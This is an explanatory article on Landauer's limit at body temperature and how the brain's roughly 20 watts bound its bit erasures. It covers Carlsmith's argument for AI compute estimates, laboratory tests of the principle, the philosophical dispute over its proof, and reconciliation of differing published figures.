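# Landauer's limit at body temperature and how much computation the brain could perform

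## Why an energy limit on computing was applied to the brain

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, enough power to erase at most roughly 7 × 10^21 bits of information per second at body temperature. This ceiling, the erasure bound, follows from a principle that the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961. Erasing a bit means setting it to a fixed value whatever it held before, so that nobody can recover the old value from the device. Under Landauer's principle, each erasure releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Dividing the brain's power by this minimum, called the Landauer limit, gives the erasure bound.

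People who forecast advanced AI took up the calculation because they wanted to know how much computing power would be enough for a machine to match human performance. Two early forecasters, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, relied heavily on the date when computer hardware would equal the brain. An obvious objection is that hardware is useless without the right software. In machine learning, the software comes from training, which uses far more computation than running the finished system: ResNet-152, an image classifier, took about a billion times as much computation to train as it uses to classify one picture. But training a system means running it many times, so estimating the computation needed for training still requires a figure for running the system. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, wanted to derive such a figure from the brain, and Carlsmith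 (2020) tried to find one in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*

He wanted a number of operations per second that would be enough for any cognitive task a human can do, such as reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week as well as an average referee. That number need not be the minimum, because the brain is only one system that can do these tasks, and a better-designed program might need far fewer operations.

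In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss gave energy use as a reason he was not worried about AI. He argued that a computer with the storage and processing power of a human mind would draw more than 10 terawatts, compared with about 10 watts for the brain, and that efficiency gains would take some 120 years to close the gap. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, objected that assuming a number of operations for the brain and then calculating how much energy they would use "will give you any answer you want". He instead asked how much computation the brain's known energy use could support.

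Ralph Merkle had tried something similar in 1989. He divided 10 watts of usable power by 5 × 10^-15 joules, his figure for the energy a nerve signal uses to jump from one gap in a nerve fibre's insulation to the next, and got 2 × 10^15 jumps per second. Sandberg replaced this figure, which was specific to nerve fibres, with a minimum energy that holds for any physical device. The only other estimate Carlsmith found that used this minimum was De Castro's from 2013, which covered the parts of the brain that make fast, automatic inferences.

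### Energy, entropy and bits

A watt is a unit of power equal to one joule of energy per second, so a 20-watt brain uses 20 joules every second. Nearly all of that energy becomes heat, which the blood carries away.

A system's entropy, S = k ln W, grows with W, the number of microscopic arrangements it could be in. Jared Kaplan, then a physics professor at Johns Hopkins University, illustrates this with a gas in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020). Gas molecules with no energy all lie on the floor of their container. When energy is added, they bounce around and can be arranged in many more ways.

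The physicist Jess Riedel, in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), describes temperature as the exchange rate between energy and entropy. The temperature of the surroundings determines how much energy it takes to push a unit of entropy into them. 1/T is the rate at which a system's entropy rises as its energy rises. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin (37 °C), kT is 4.28 × 10^-21 joules. Physicists use kT as the natural unit for energies on the scale of single molecules.

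Claude Shannon introduced a separate entropy in information theory to measure uncertainty. If a device could be in several states with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its Shannon entropy in bits is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. A memory cell that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 has an entropy of one bit. A cell that holds 0 nine times out of ten has only 0.47 bits, because an observer could usually guess its contents. A set of m two-state cells has 2^m possible arrangements and can hold m bits, so each bit corresponds to k ln 2 of physical entropy. This is the source of the ln 2 in the Landauer limit.

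### Floating-point operations

Forecasters usually express computing power in floating-point operations (FLOPs). A FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation, as significant digits and an exponent. FLOP/s is the number of these a machine does in a second. In 2020, a V100, a graphics processor that cost about $10,000, could do 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could do about 4 × 10^17.

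A FLOP also has a precision, the number of bits the computer uses for each number. Common choices are 4, 8, 16 and 32. Four bits can distinguish 16 values, eight bits 256, and 32 bits about 4.3 billion. Precision matters for an argument about erasure because a computer erases more bits when it overwrites a 32-bit number than when it overwrites a 4-bit number. A FLOP/s figure leaves out other things a computer needs, such as memory and the speed at which data moves around. Carlsmith assumed both were adequate, so his figures alone do not show which actual machines could perform the brain's tasks.

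### Spikes, synapses and ATP

The brain has around 100 billion neurons, cells that specialise in signalling. Pumps in a neuron's outer membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and other ions different inside and outside the cell, which produces a voltage across the membrane. When that voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions rush through, and the voltage briefly jumps. This pulse, called a spike or action potential, travels down the axon, the long fibre that leads away from the cell body, to a synapse, a junction with another neuron across a thin gap. There the spike lets calcium into the axon's tip, which can trigger the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters. These drift across the gap and bind to receptors on the receiving neuron, opening channels that raise or lower its voltage slightly, by an amount that neuroscientists summarise as the synapse's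 weight. The pumps must then move the ions back, using ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. Splitting one ATP molecule releases roughly 20 to 25 kT.

### What a limit from physics had to offer

The most common way to estimate the brain's computing power is to count the spikes that arrive at synapses. Carlsmith finds it most plausible that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and that each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second, which means 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses per second. Researchers then assign a number of operations to each arriving spike. Published estimates that use this method mostly range from 10^12 to 10^17 operations per second, and they differ mainly in their synapse counts and firing rates. Their agreement is weak evidence that the method is sound, because they all use it.

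These estimates all assume that the brain computes mainly through spikes arriving at synapses, and that the rest of the cell's chemistry adds little. Paul Thagard instead counted proteins as processors and arrived at 10^21 calculations per second. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in a 2008 study of brain emulation, gave figures for different levels of detail, from 10^15 FLOP/s for a coarse model of neural populations to 10^43 for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules.

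Neuroscientists did not know enough to choose between these. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet as of 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested standard neuroscience methods on a simulation of an old microprocessor, whose workings engineers understand completely. The methods revealed interesting patterns but did not give a meaningful account of how the chip processes information.

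Landauer's principle applies to any device, so a physicist can use the brain's power and temperature to calculate the maximum number of bits it could erase per second, without knowing how it computes. Even if proteins inside neurons were doing a great deal of hidden computing, erasing a bit would require the same minimum energy there as it does in synapses.

Kaplan thought the bound was useful for this reason, as a reply to people who hold that "we really just don't know" how much the brain computes. He also thought it was extremely loose, and compared it to capping the number of fraudulent votes in a US presidential election at the population of the world. David Wolpert, who studies the physics of computation at the Santa Fe Institute, accepted it as a first-pass upper bound on erasures in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020). He thought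 anyone who believes that replicating the brain's computation takes much more than 10^22 FLOP/s has to address the bound.

A physical limit is useful here only if it is low enough to rule something out, and some limits are too high. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd calculated the maximum computing speed of one kilogram of matter in a one-litre volume. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time of πħ/2E for a system with energy E to change from one state to a distinguishable one, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A computer can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, however the energy is divided among its parts. Using the entire mass-energy of a kilogram, 9 × 10^16 joules by E = mc², Lloyd got a limit of about 5 × 10^50 operations per second. A machine using its full memory at that limit would have turned all its matter into energy, and the memory would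 look "like a thermonuclear explosion", in Lloyd's words. Even for ordinary matter, with one bit stored on each atomic nucleus, he estimated about 10^40 operations per second.

The ceiling of 5 × 10^50 lies above every estimate just given, including the one for simulating single molecules, so it rules none of them out. The erasure bound is almost 29 orders of magnitude lower and falls inside the disputed range, far above the usual estimates from synapse counts and far below those for molecular simulations. It is so much lower because it is based only on the energy the brain uses each second and the minimum energy needed per erasure at body temperature, and leaves out the energy contained in the brain's mass.

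The erasure bound is tighter than Lloyd's ceiling, but it applies only to erasures, while Lloyd's ceiling applies to every operation a computer performs. Flipping a bit erases nothing, because the old value can be worked out from the new one, so Landauer's principle sets no minimum heat for it. Deriving a cap on FLOP/s from a cap on erasures therefore requires a claim about how the brain's computation relates to its erasures.

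### The argument in four premises

Carlsmith gave Kaplan and Riedel a short version of the argument, which is that the brain can perform no more than about 10^22 erasures per second and that, if so, replicating what it does is unlikely to take more than 10^22 FLOP/s. The full version has four premises.

1. Erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat.
2. The brain dissipates about 20 watts at 310 kelvin, so it can erase no more than about 7 × 10^21 bits per second.
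3. Each useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit, on average.
4. One FLOP is enough to replace such an operation, on average.

If all four hold, then about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software.

Physics sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, and the brain's power and temperature can be measured without knowing how the brain computes. But the claim that the brain's useful operations erase bits is about how it computes, which the method was supposed to avoid. This claim is still much weaker than the ones synapse counters rely on, since it does not specify what the operations are or where in the brain they happen. Similar claims appear elsewhere as working assumptions. For example, *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a paper on the energy efficiency of AI, assumes that a system's intelligence is proportional to the number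 of irreversible operations its algorithm carries out, meaning operations that cannot be undone without using additional resources. This assumption makes the mathematics tractable, but it is not evidence about brains.

A formula shows how much rests on the two claims about operations. Let P be the brain's power, e the average number of bits that a useful operation erases, and f the average number of FLOPs it takes to replace one. The brain can then perform at most P/(e kT ln 2) useful operations per second, and the computing power that would suffice to match it is at most

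(P / kT ln 2) × (f / e).

The third premise is that e is at least 1, and the fourth is that f is at most 1. Together they keep the second factor from exceeding 1. The ceiling would rise a hundredfold if useful operations erased only a hundredth of a bit on average, or if each one took 100 FLOPs to replace. Only the ratio of f to e matters, so if each operation took 100 FLOPs to replace but also erased 100 bits, the ceiling would still be about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, even though the fourth premise would be false.

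## What erasing a bit costs and why

In lectures in 1948, John von Neumann asked whether a computer at temperature T has to give off heat (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025, *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*). Landauer, then at IBM, answered in a 1961 paper that it does whenever it throws information away. Physicists call an operation logically irreversible if you can't work out its input from its output. Erasing a bit is the simplest example.

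### One particle in a cylinder

A cylinder at temperature T can store one bit if it contains a single gas particle and has a thin removable wall across the middle and a piston at the top. The bit is 1 if the particle is in the top half and 0 if it is in the bottom half, and each is equally likely. To erase the bit, an experimenter pulls out the wall and slowly pushes the piston down until only the bottom half is left. The particle must now be in the bottom half, so the bit is 0 whatever it was before.

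Sagawa (2013), in *Thermodynamic and Logical Reversibilities Revisited*, calculates the work this takes. Pulling out the wall takes none. Pushing the piston does, because the particle keeps hitting it. By the ideal gas law, one particle in a volume v exerts an average pressure of kT/v, so shrinking the volume by a small amount dv takes work of (kT/v) dv. Adding up these amounts from the full volume V down to V/2 gives

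W = ∫ (kT/v) dv = kT ln V − kT ln(V/2) = kT ln 2.

The walls keep the particle at temperature T, and its average energy depends only on temperature, so it ends with as much energy as it started with. All the work therefore leaves through the walls as heat. At 310 kelvin, this heat is 2.97 × 10^-21 joules.

The piston has to move slowly. A fast piston speeds the particle up before the walls can carry the extra energy away, so the pressure rises above kT/v and the experimenter does more work.

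This calculation gives the energy needed to erase a bit in one device. The second law of thermodynamics extends the result to other devices, because it says that total entropy cannot fall on average. A memory cell that is equally likely to be in either of two states has k ln 2 of entropy from that uncertainty, and a cell that is certain to hold 0 has none. Resetting the cell to 0 therefore lowers its entropy by k ln 2, so the entropy of something else must rise by at least as much. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, so Q must be at least kT ln 2.

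The entropy could go into other parts of the device instead, such as the random motion of molecules that store no information. But those parts can hold only a finite amount. Riedel told Open Philanthropy that a brain or computer that runs continuously eventually has to push entropy into the environment.

The argument also assumes that the cell's two states are physically alike. If the compartment for 0 is instead twice as large as the one for 1, Sagawa's formula for unequal compartments gives an average of only 0.35 kT for erasing an evenly random bit. This is half the usual minimum, because the particle always finishes in the larger compartment. But writing a 1 later means squeezing the particle into the smaller compartment, which takes kT ln 2. If half the bits written are 1s, writing adds 0.35 kT on average, and the full cycle of writing and erasing takes kT ln 2. A brain that reuses its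 memory therefore could not get below the limit just by using states of unequal size.

### Predictable bits and logic gates

Landauer's formula covers a special case, with two equally likely states and surroundings at a single temperature. Wolpert told Open Philanthropy that physicists in 1961 had only the theory of systems at equilibrium, and were applying it to computers, which are far from equilibrium. Stochastic thermodynamics, a newer theory of small systems driven away from equilibrium, gives a more general minimum:

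heat released ≥ kT ln 2 × (H before − H after),

where H is the Shannon entropy in bits of the device's possible states. The right-hand side is the Landauer cost. In this form the formula assumes that the device's states have equal internal entropy, as the two halves of the cylinder do.

For an evenly random bit, H falls from 1 to 0, so the Landauer cost is kT ln 2, as before.

A bit that is 1 nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so erasing it takes at least 0.47 kT ln 2 of work, or 1.4 × 10^-21 joules. In the cylinder, the reduction comes from work the experimenter recovers before removing the wall. The experimenter lets the wall slide slowly until the top compartment, where the particle usually is, fills nine tenths of the cylinder. The particle usually pushes the wall outward as it moves, and on average the experimenter gets back 0.53 kT ln 2 of work. Removing the wall and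 compressing the particle into the bottom half then takes the full kT ln 2, so the net work is 0.47 kT ln 2.

The erasure bound is therefore a count of bits that are equally likely to be 0 or 1. If each bit had a 90% chance of being 1, the same 20 watts could power about twice as many erasures, 1.4 × 10^22 per second.

An AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. Suppose it replaces two independent, evenly random inputs with its output. The inputs have 2 bits of entropy. The output is 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so its entropy is 0.81 bits. The gate therefore loses 2 − 0.81 = 1.19 bits and must release at least 3.5 × 10^-21 joules of heat on average. The loss is more than one bit, even though four possible inputs become two possible outputs, because an output that is usually 0 carries less than one bit.

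*The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (Condon, Doty and colleagues, 2026) shows how the most efficient gate would divide this heat among its inputs. In units of kT ln 2, the gate releases log₂(q/p) on each input, where p is the probability of that input and q is the probability of the output it produces. Take an AND gate whose four inputs are equally likely. Only the input 11 gives 1, so p and q are both a quarter and the gate releases nothing. The other three inputs all give 0, so q is three quarters and the gate releases log₂ 3 = 1.58 on each. Those three occur three quarters of the time, so the average is 1.19.

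If the gate wrote its output into a blank cell and kept both inputs, the minimum heat required by Landauer's limit would be zero. Erasing the inputs later would release heat.

### Logical and thermodynamic irreversibility

"Irreversible" has two meanings here, and Wolpert told Open Philanthropy that popular discussions of Landauer's principle often confuse them. An operation is logically irreversible if its output doesn't determine its input. A physical process is thermodynamically irreversible if it raises total entropy, which means some of the energy used for it can't be recovered.

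Erasing a bit is always logically irreversible, but it can be thermodynamically reversible. After the slow compression in the cylinder, the experimenter can let the piston rise slowly again. The particle pushes it up, doing kT ln 2 of work and drawing the same amount of heat back in through the walls. When the experimenter puts the wall back, the particle is equally likely to be in either half, as at the start. The experimenter has recovered all the energy, but the old bit is still gone, since the particle may not be in the half where it began.

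Copying a bit into a blank cell is logically reversible, because anyone who reads the result can work out what was there before. Sagawa shows that the heat released by copying can approach zero as the copying slows, though at any finite speed some heat is always released.

| Operation | Heat released in the slow limit | Heat released at finite speed |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing an evenly random bit | kT ln 2, all recoverable | More than kT ln 2 |
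| Copying a bit into a blank cell | None | More than zero |

Condon and colleagues put both kinds of irreversibility into one equation:

heat released = Landauer cost + entropy production.

The Landauer cost depends only on the operation and the probabilities of its inputs. Any heat the device releases beyond that is entropy production, which depends on the hardware and is zero only if the process is thermodynamically reversible. For example, a device designed to erase bits that are equally likely to be 0 or 1 releases kT ln 2 per bit, even when it runs arbitrarily slowly. If 90% of the bits are actually 1s, their Landauer cost is only 0.47 kT ln 2 per bit, and the remaining 0.53 kT ln 2 is entropy production.

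A device can also waste energy because it lacks information that exists somewhere else. Condon and colleagues imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who have copies of the same random bit but cannot communicate. Alice erases hers. For the pair, this is logically reversible, since Alice's bit could be restored from Bob's. But Alice cannot use Bob's copy, so she still has to release kT ln 2 of heat, all of it entropy production. A correlation reduces the heat an erasure must release only if the erasing mechanism can use it. Some of the brain's bits are correlated across long distances, so parts of the brain could be in Alice's position.

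The erasure bound also depends on where the randomness comes from. Slowly turning a known 0 into a random bit draws kT ln 2 of heat from the surroundings, and erasing that bit releases it again. Condon and colleagues compare this to "taking a loan and then paying it back". A device that did this could erase any number of bits without releasing net heat, so its power use would not limit its erasures. But it would have to extract work from each bit while the bit became random, as the rising piston does. If noise or new input scrambles the bit without doing useful work, the device recovers no energy, and the next erasure releases the full kT ln 2. Dividing the brain's power by the Landauer limit assumes that the brain does not recover energy in this way.

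### Laboratory tests

For about fifty years nobody tested the principle directly. The heat from one erasure is far too small for an ordinary thermometer to detect. Physicists got around this by holding a microscopic particle with known forces, filming its path, and calculating the work and heat from its motion.

In 2012, a team that included Antoine Bérut, Artyom Petrosyan and Sergio Ciliberto reported the first such test, which those three described more fully in *Information and thermodynamics* (2015). The team suspended a two-micrometre-wide glass bead in water and trapped it with a laser that jumped between two positions 10,000 times a second. The bead could settle at either position, so it acted as a one-bit memory. At full laser power, the energy barrier between the positions was more than 8 kT, so the bead would take about 3,000 seconds to cross by chance.

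To erase the bit, the researchers cut the laser power until the barrier was about 2.2 kT. They then moved the water past the bead so that a steadily growing force pushed the bead towards the position for 0, and turned the power back up. They repeated this a few hundred times for each combination of force and duration. The average heat fell as they pushed more slowly, and extrapolating to an infinitely slow push gave 0.72 kT, compared with the predicted kT ln 2, or about 0.69 kT. Each average had an error of about 0.15 kT.

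This figure comes only from the trials in which the bead ended up in the right place. In one set of 40-second pushes, the force was too weak and about a fifth of the trials failed. The general formula gives a lower minimum of 0.19 kT for such incomplete erasure, and Bérut and colleagues measured 0.26 kT over all the trials in that set. The Landauer limit applies only to the average. Some single trials released less heat than the limit, and a few absorbed heat, because random collisions with water molecules pushed the bead the right way.

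Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, erased bits more completely. They tracked a fluorescent particle 200 nanometres across in water, taking an image every 10 milliseconds. After each image, a computer set the voltage on nearby electrodes so that the particle moved as if it were in a double well with a barrier of 13 kT, high enough that the particle almost never crossed by accident.

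The work per erasure approached 0.71 ± 0.03 kT in the slow limit. In a control, the researchers lowered and raised the same barrier without pushing the particle to either side. The particle could end up in either well, so they had not erased anything, and the work approached 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. Moving the barrier therefore took almost no work by itself, which is the best evidence that the work of erasure comes from turning two possible states into one.

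Both teams reported energy in multiples of kT, so the comparison with ln 2 does not depend on the exact temperature of the water. Other groups have used very different devices and temperatures. In 2016, Jeongmin Hong and colleagues used a laser probe to measure the energy lost when nanomagnets switched. These are tiny magnets that store a bit in the direction they point. At 300 kelvin the loss was 4.2 × 10^-21 joules per bit, about 44 per cent above the limit. Two years later, Rocco Gaudenzi and colleagues erased bits stored in magnetic molecules at 1 kelvin, where the limit is only about 10^-23 joules, and found that the energy lost was at the limit. Neri and López-Suárez also came close to the limit with a micro-mechanical bit (*Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature*, 2016).

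Another experiment did the reverse, turning information into work. The review *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* reports that Koski and colleagues extracted nearly kT ln 2 of work per bit at around 0.1 kelvin from a single-electron box, two small pieces of metal that an electron can tunnel between. The review also reports a logically reversible operation that released just 0.01 kT, on a bit with an energy of 30 kT. This supports the prediction that operations that lose no information can release much less energy than the limit.

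Two recent experiments test related ideas without measuring the heat released by an erasure. *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* (2026) describes a bit stored in the position of a vortex, a tiny whirl of current in a superconductor. The researchers drove the vortex back and forth between two wells, and under some conditions the work was below kT ln 2. This is consistent with the limit because a steady back-and-forth drive erases nothing, and those conditions would not work for a memory. They estimate that operating the vortex as a memory bit would take more energy than the limit, but less than ten times as much.

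Aimet, Tajik and colleagues (2024), in *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime*, tested a general form of the principle on two clouds of ultracold rubidium atoms. Atoms could tunnel between the clouds until the researchers separated them by raising a barrier within about 2 milliseconds. The researchers then used interference patterns to reconstruct the clouds' joint quantum state at times up to 65 milliseconds. They treated one stretch of the clouds as the system and the rest as its environment, and tracked the system's entropy and the energy passing into the environment. The results agreed with quantum field theory. The experiment erased no bits, so it did not measure the heat per bit, but it extends the evidence for the principle to systems of many interacting particles.

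The erasure experiments show that slowly erasing a single bit takes about kT ln 2 of energy on average, in several kinds of device. The conclusion that no device could do better comes from the second law, because experiments cannot show it. The experiments also don't show that a whole machine could run at the limit. Jun and colleagues, for example, counted the work done on the particle but not the energy used by the camera, computer and light source.

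### The dispute over the proof

*Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) says that the principle follows "directly and rigorously" from statistical physics. Jun and colleagues noted in 2014 that most physicists accepted the theory, but that some physicists and philosophers remained sceptical. The sceptics' objections could raise or lower the limit on the brain. The brain could erase more bits than the erasure bound allows if erasing a bit can take less energy than kT ln 2, but it must erase fewer if erasure always takes more.

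Much of the dispute is about Maxwell's demon, a thought experiment from 1867 in which a demon watches the molecules in a box and opens a small door to let fast ones through one way and slow ones the other. This creates a temperature difference without any work, which seems to break the second law. In 1982 Charles Bennett argued that the demon must record what it sees and eventually erase those records, and that the energy needed to erase them cancels what it gains by sorting.

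The philosophers John Earman and John Norton replied in papers of 1998 and 1999 that this argument is either circular or unsupported. If the demon already obeys the second law, it cannot break it, and talking about information adds nothing. Otherwise, defenders of Landauer's principle cannot use the second law to prove it. Bennett conceded in 2003 that the principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law, but thought it still helps explain why the demon fails. The objection does not undermine the erasure bound, because anyone using the bound can assume that the brain obeys the second law.

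Norton raised a more serious objection in 2005, arguing that nobody had proved a general minimum. The usual proof assigns k ln 2 of entropy to a cell holding a random bit. Norton objected that the particle in such a cell is in one half or the other, even if nobody knows which, so it should not be assigned the entropy of a particle free to move through the whole cell. On his account, the entropy arises when the experimenter removes the wall between the halves and the particle spreads out, and nobody had shown that every way of erasing a bit must include a step like this. If some method avoided it, erasure might dissipate less than kT ln 2, and the brain might be able to perform more erasures than the bound allows.

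James Ladyman, Stuart Presnell, Anthony Short and Berry Groisman replied in 2007 with a proof that starts from the second law. They put the erasing device into a cycle. The particle starts in the bottom half of the cylinder and slowly pushes the piston up, which yields kT ln 2 of work. The wall is put back in the middle, leaving the particle in a random half, and the device then moves it to the bottom half. If the device needs less than kT ln 2 of work on average, the cycle can repeat forever and turn heat from the surroundings into work with no other effect, which the second law forbids. This argument does not need to assign any entropy to an unknown bit.

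Norton answered in 2011 that the cycle relies on steps no real machine could carry out. A piston light enough for one particle to push would jitter with thermal motion, and a slow, controlled expansion would be impossible. This challenges the proof, but it does not provide a way to erase a bit that dissipates less energy. To stay below the limit over many cycles, the brain would still need a mechanism that would break the second law if combined with an ideal piston, and nobody has found such a mechanism.

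There is one known way to erase a bit without using energy. In 2011 Joan Vaccaro and Stephen Barnett showed that a device could in principle use another conserved quantity instead, such as angular momentum. This would permit more erasures than the bound allows, but Riedel told Open Philanthropy that it is not relevant to the brain.

In 2011 and 2013, Norton developed a further consequence of his point about jitter that would lower the bound. Thermal motion can undo a molecular-scale step as easily as complete it unless something drives the step forward, and driving it creates entropy. He calculated that making a step twenty times as likely to have finished as to have slipped back creates at least k ln 20 of entropy, or about 3k. The matching heat is about 3 kT, more than four times the Landauer limit. If each erasure needed at least one such step, 20 watts could power only about 1.6 × 10^21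 erasures per second.

The control experiment by Jun and colleagues does not refute this, even though it came close to zero work. Norton argues that whatever drives the process must dissipate energy, and they did not count the energy used by that equipment. His argument also applies to logically reversible steps, for which the Landauer limit sets no minimum energy. If he is right about those steps, the brain's power would limit the rate of its molecular-scale operations even when they erase nothing.

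## Dividing twenty watts by the cost of one erasure

If erasing an evenly random bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, then working out the erasure bound takes only two measurements, the brain's temperature and its power. Boltzmann's constant is 1.381 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, the brain is at about 310 kelvin, and ln 2 is 0.693. The least heat per erasure is therefore

1.381 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 = 2.97 × 10^-21 joules.

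The brain gives off about 20 joules of heat every second, so the most bits it could erase in a second is

20 / (2.97 × 10^-21) = 6.7 × 10^21.

The brain stores almost no energy, so it can't exceed this figure by much by saving energy up and using it in bursts. Georgiev, Kolev and colleagues (2020) point out in *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* that the brain has no glucose store of its own and that people lose consciousness within seconds if their blood sugar suddenly drops or blood flow to the brain briefly stops. Over periods longer than a few seconds, the brain can use only the energy that the blood brings in.

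### The bound as a flow of entropy

The same number can be calculated from entropy, without using the energy of an erasure. Heat leaving the brain with power P at temperature T carries away entropy at a rate of P/T, which for 20 watts at 310 kelvin is 0.065 watts per kelvin. One bit corresponds to k ln 2 of entropy, or 9.57 × 10^-24 joules per kelvin. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 6.7 × 10^21 bits per second. The two methods agree because P/T divided by k ln 2 equals P divided by kT ln 2.

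*The Landauer Limit and Thermodynamics of Biological Systems*, by Wolpert and Grochow, defines the cost of erasing a bit as the least entropy that must go into the environment. By this definition, the most bits the brain could erase each second equals the total entropy it exports each second, measured in bits. That many bits would fill about 840 million one-terabyte drives every second.

The true number of erasures must be lower than 6.7 × 10^21 per second, because the brain could reach that rate only if erasing bits were its sole source of entropy. Everything in the brain that creates entropy adds to the amount it exports, whether or not it has anything to do with information. When sodium ions leak into a resting neuron and its pumps push them out again, the neuron gives off heat but may not have lost any bits. Riedel told Open Philanthropy that the vast majority of what goes on in the brain,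 such as cell maintenance, generates entropy without contributing to its computations.

### Shares for each neuron and synapse

Georgiev and colleagues use a count of 86 billion neurons. Dividing the bound equally among them allows each neuron up to about 8 × 10^10 erasures per second, or one every 13 picoseconds. At that rate, a neuron could perform about 78 million erasures during a spike, which lasts about a millisecond. If the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, dividing the bound among them instead allows each synapse between 7 million and 70 million erasures per second.

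Between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses each second, so the bound allows between 7 million and 700 million erasures per arriving spike. Carlsmith budgets 1 to 100 FLOPs for the effect of each arrival, so the bound would allow a great deal of computing that his estimate leaves out.

Dividing the erasures equally among neurons gives only an average. According to figures in Georgiev and colleagues, a neuron in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, uses 2.4 times as much energy as the average neuron in the whole brain, so its share would be nearly 2 × 10^11 erasures per second.

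### Why published figures differ

Some of the disagreement is just rounding. Carlsmith rounded the Landauer limit to 3 × 10^-21 joules and got 7 × 10^21. The notes of his conversations with physicists use 10^22, the nearest power of ten, while keeping only the exponent gives 10^21. Carlsmith also gives 10^21 FLOP/s, but that is a different quantity because it assumes a machine that erases eight bits in each operation.

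Georgiev and colleagues got 1.2 × 10^21 because they divided a smaller amount of power. They counted only the energy from the cortex's glucose consumption that cells capture in ATP, which came to 4.43 watts. They then subtracted 0.36 watts for maintaining the membrane voltage of resting neurons and 0.41 watts for glia, the cells that support neurons. That left 3.66 watts for spiking, enough for 1.2 × 10^21 erasures per second at the limit.

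Their calculation is narrower than the usual one in three ways. It covers only the cortex, which lowers the power by a factor of 2.2. It also leaves out the heat that cells release while making ATP (another factor of 2.3) and resting neurons and glia (a further factor of 1.2). Undoing all three raises the result about sixfold, to 7.4 × 10^21, slightly above the usual figure. The two calculations therefore use the same physics and nearly the same estimate of the brain's energy use.

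Even 3.66 watts may be too high an estimate for spiking. Georgiev and colleagues assumed that all the remaining energy went to spikes, which would let the average cortical neuron fire 9.6 times per second, but Carlsmith's most plausible range is 0.1 to 1 spikes per second.

Sandberg also used 20 watts but got 1.6 × 10^22 erasures per second, which is too high by a factor of 2.3. His paper gives the formula correctly as kT ln 2, but it puts the limit at body temperature at 1.3 × 10^-21 joules, less than half the correct value. He probably used a base-ten logarithm by mistake. The base-ten logarithm of 2 is 0.301, while the natural logarithm is 0.693, and 0.301 kT at 310 kelvin is 1.288 × 10^-21 joules, which rounds to his figure. Dividing 20 watts by this unrounded value gives 1.55 × 10^22, which rounds to his answer, whereas dividing by 1.3 × 10^-21 gives 1.5 × 10^22.

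The mistake affects his later comparison of synapses with the Landauer limit. Using 8,000 synapses per neuron, he calculated that each synapse could perform at most 20 million irreversible operations per second. Simulating a small piece of neuron with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a detailed model of ion currents, takes about 1.2 million FLOP/s. He concluded that a synapse was within a factor of 17 of the limit and therefore "fairly computationally efficient". With the natural logarithm, the maximum is 8.4 million operations per second and the factor is 7, which would make synapses look even more efficient. But the comparison assumes that a synapse does as much computing as it takes to simulate one, which is a much bigger source of uncertainty than the logarithm.

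### Running the calculation backwards

One can also assume an amount of computing and calculate the minimum power it would need. Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, did this with a model in which groups of neurons form spheres and store information in repeating patterns of electrical activity. They estimated that such a brain could perform 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

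*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives the arithmetic behind the same estimate. It assumes that each FLOP erases 128 bits, for a total of 8 × 10^20 erasures per second. At 37 °C, these erasures would release at least 2.37 watts. Ma and Guo divide the brain's 15 to 20 watts into about 3 for computing and communication, 9 for keeping warm, and 3 to 8 for other biological processes. Since 2.37 is 79% of 3, they conclude that the brain's energy efficiency is as high as 79%.

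This is much weaker evidence than it sounds. The 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s is the most that Ma and Guo's model could perform, not a measured rate, and nobody has shown that the brain erases 128 bits for each of the model's operations. The percentage also depends heavily on which power is used. Dividing by the full 20 watts gives 12%, but dividing by the 0.1 watts that the neuroscientists William Levy and Victoria Calvert assign to computation in the cortex gives about 2,400%, which Landauer's principle forbids. If Levy and Calvert are right and computation elsewhere in the brain doesn't use vastly more power, the computing cells could not be erasing as many bits as Ma and Guo's calculation requires.

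### How much of the brain's power to count

Estimates of the brain's power mostly fall between 10 and 20 watts, the range that the review *Information Thermodynamics* also gives. Part of the spread may arise because some estimates count only usable power and others count all the heat the brain gives off. Burning a mole of glucose releases 2,801 kilojoules, but Georgiev and colleagues calculate that only 1,235 kilojoules become energy available from ATP. The rest turns into heat while the cell makes the ATP. On their figures for glucose use, the whole brain gets 9.6 watts from ATP but gives off 21.8 watts of heat. Merkle's 1989 figure of 10 watts was for usable power, which fits this explanation.

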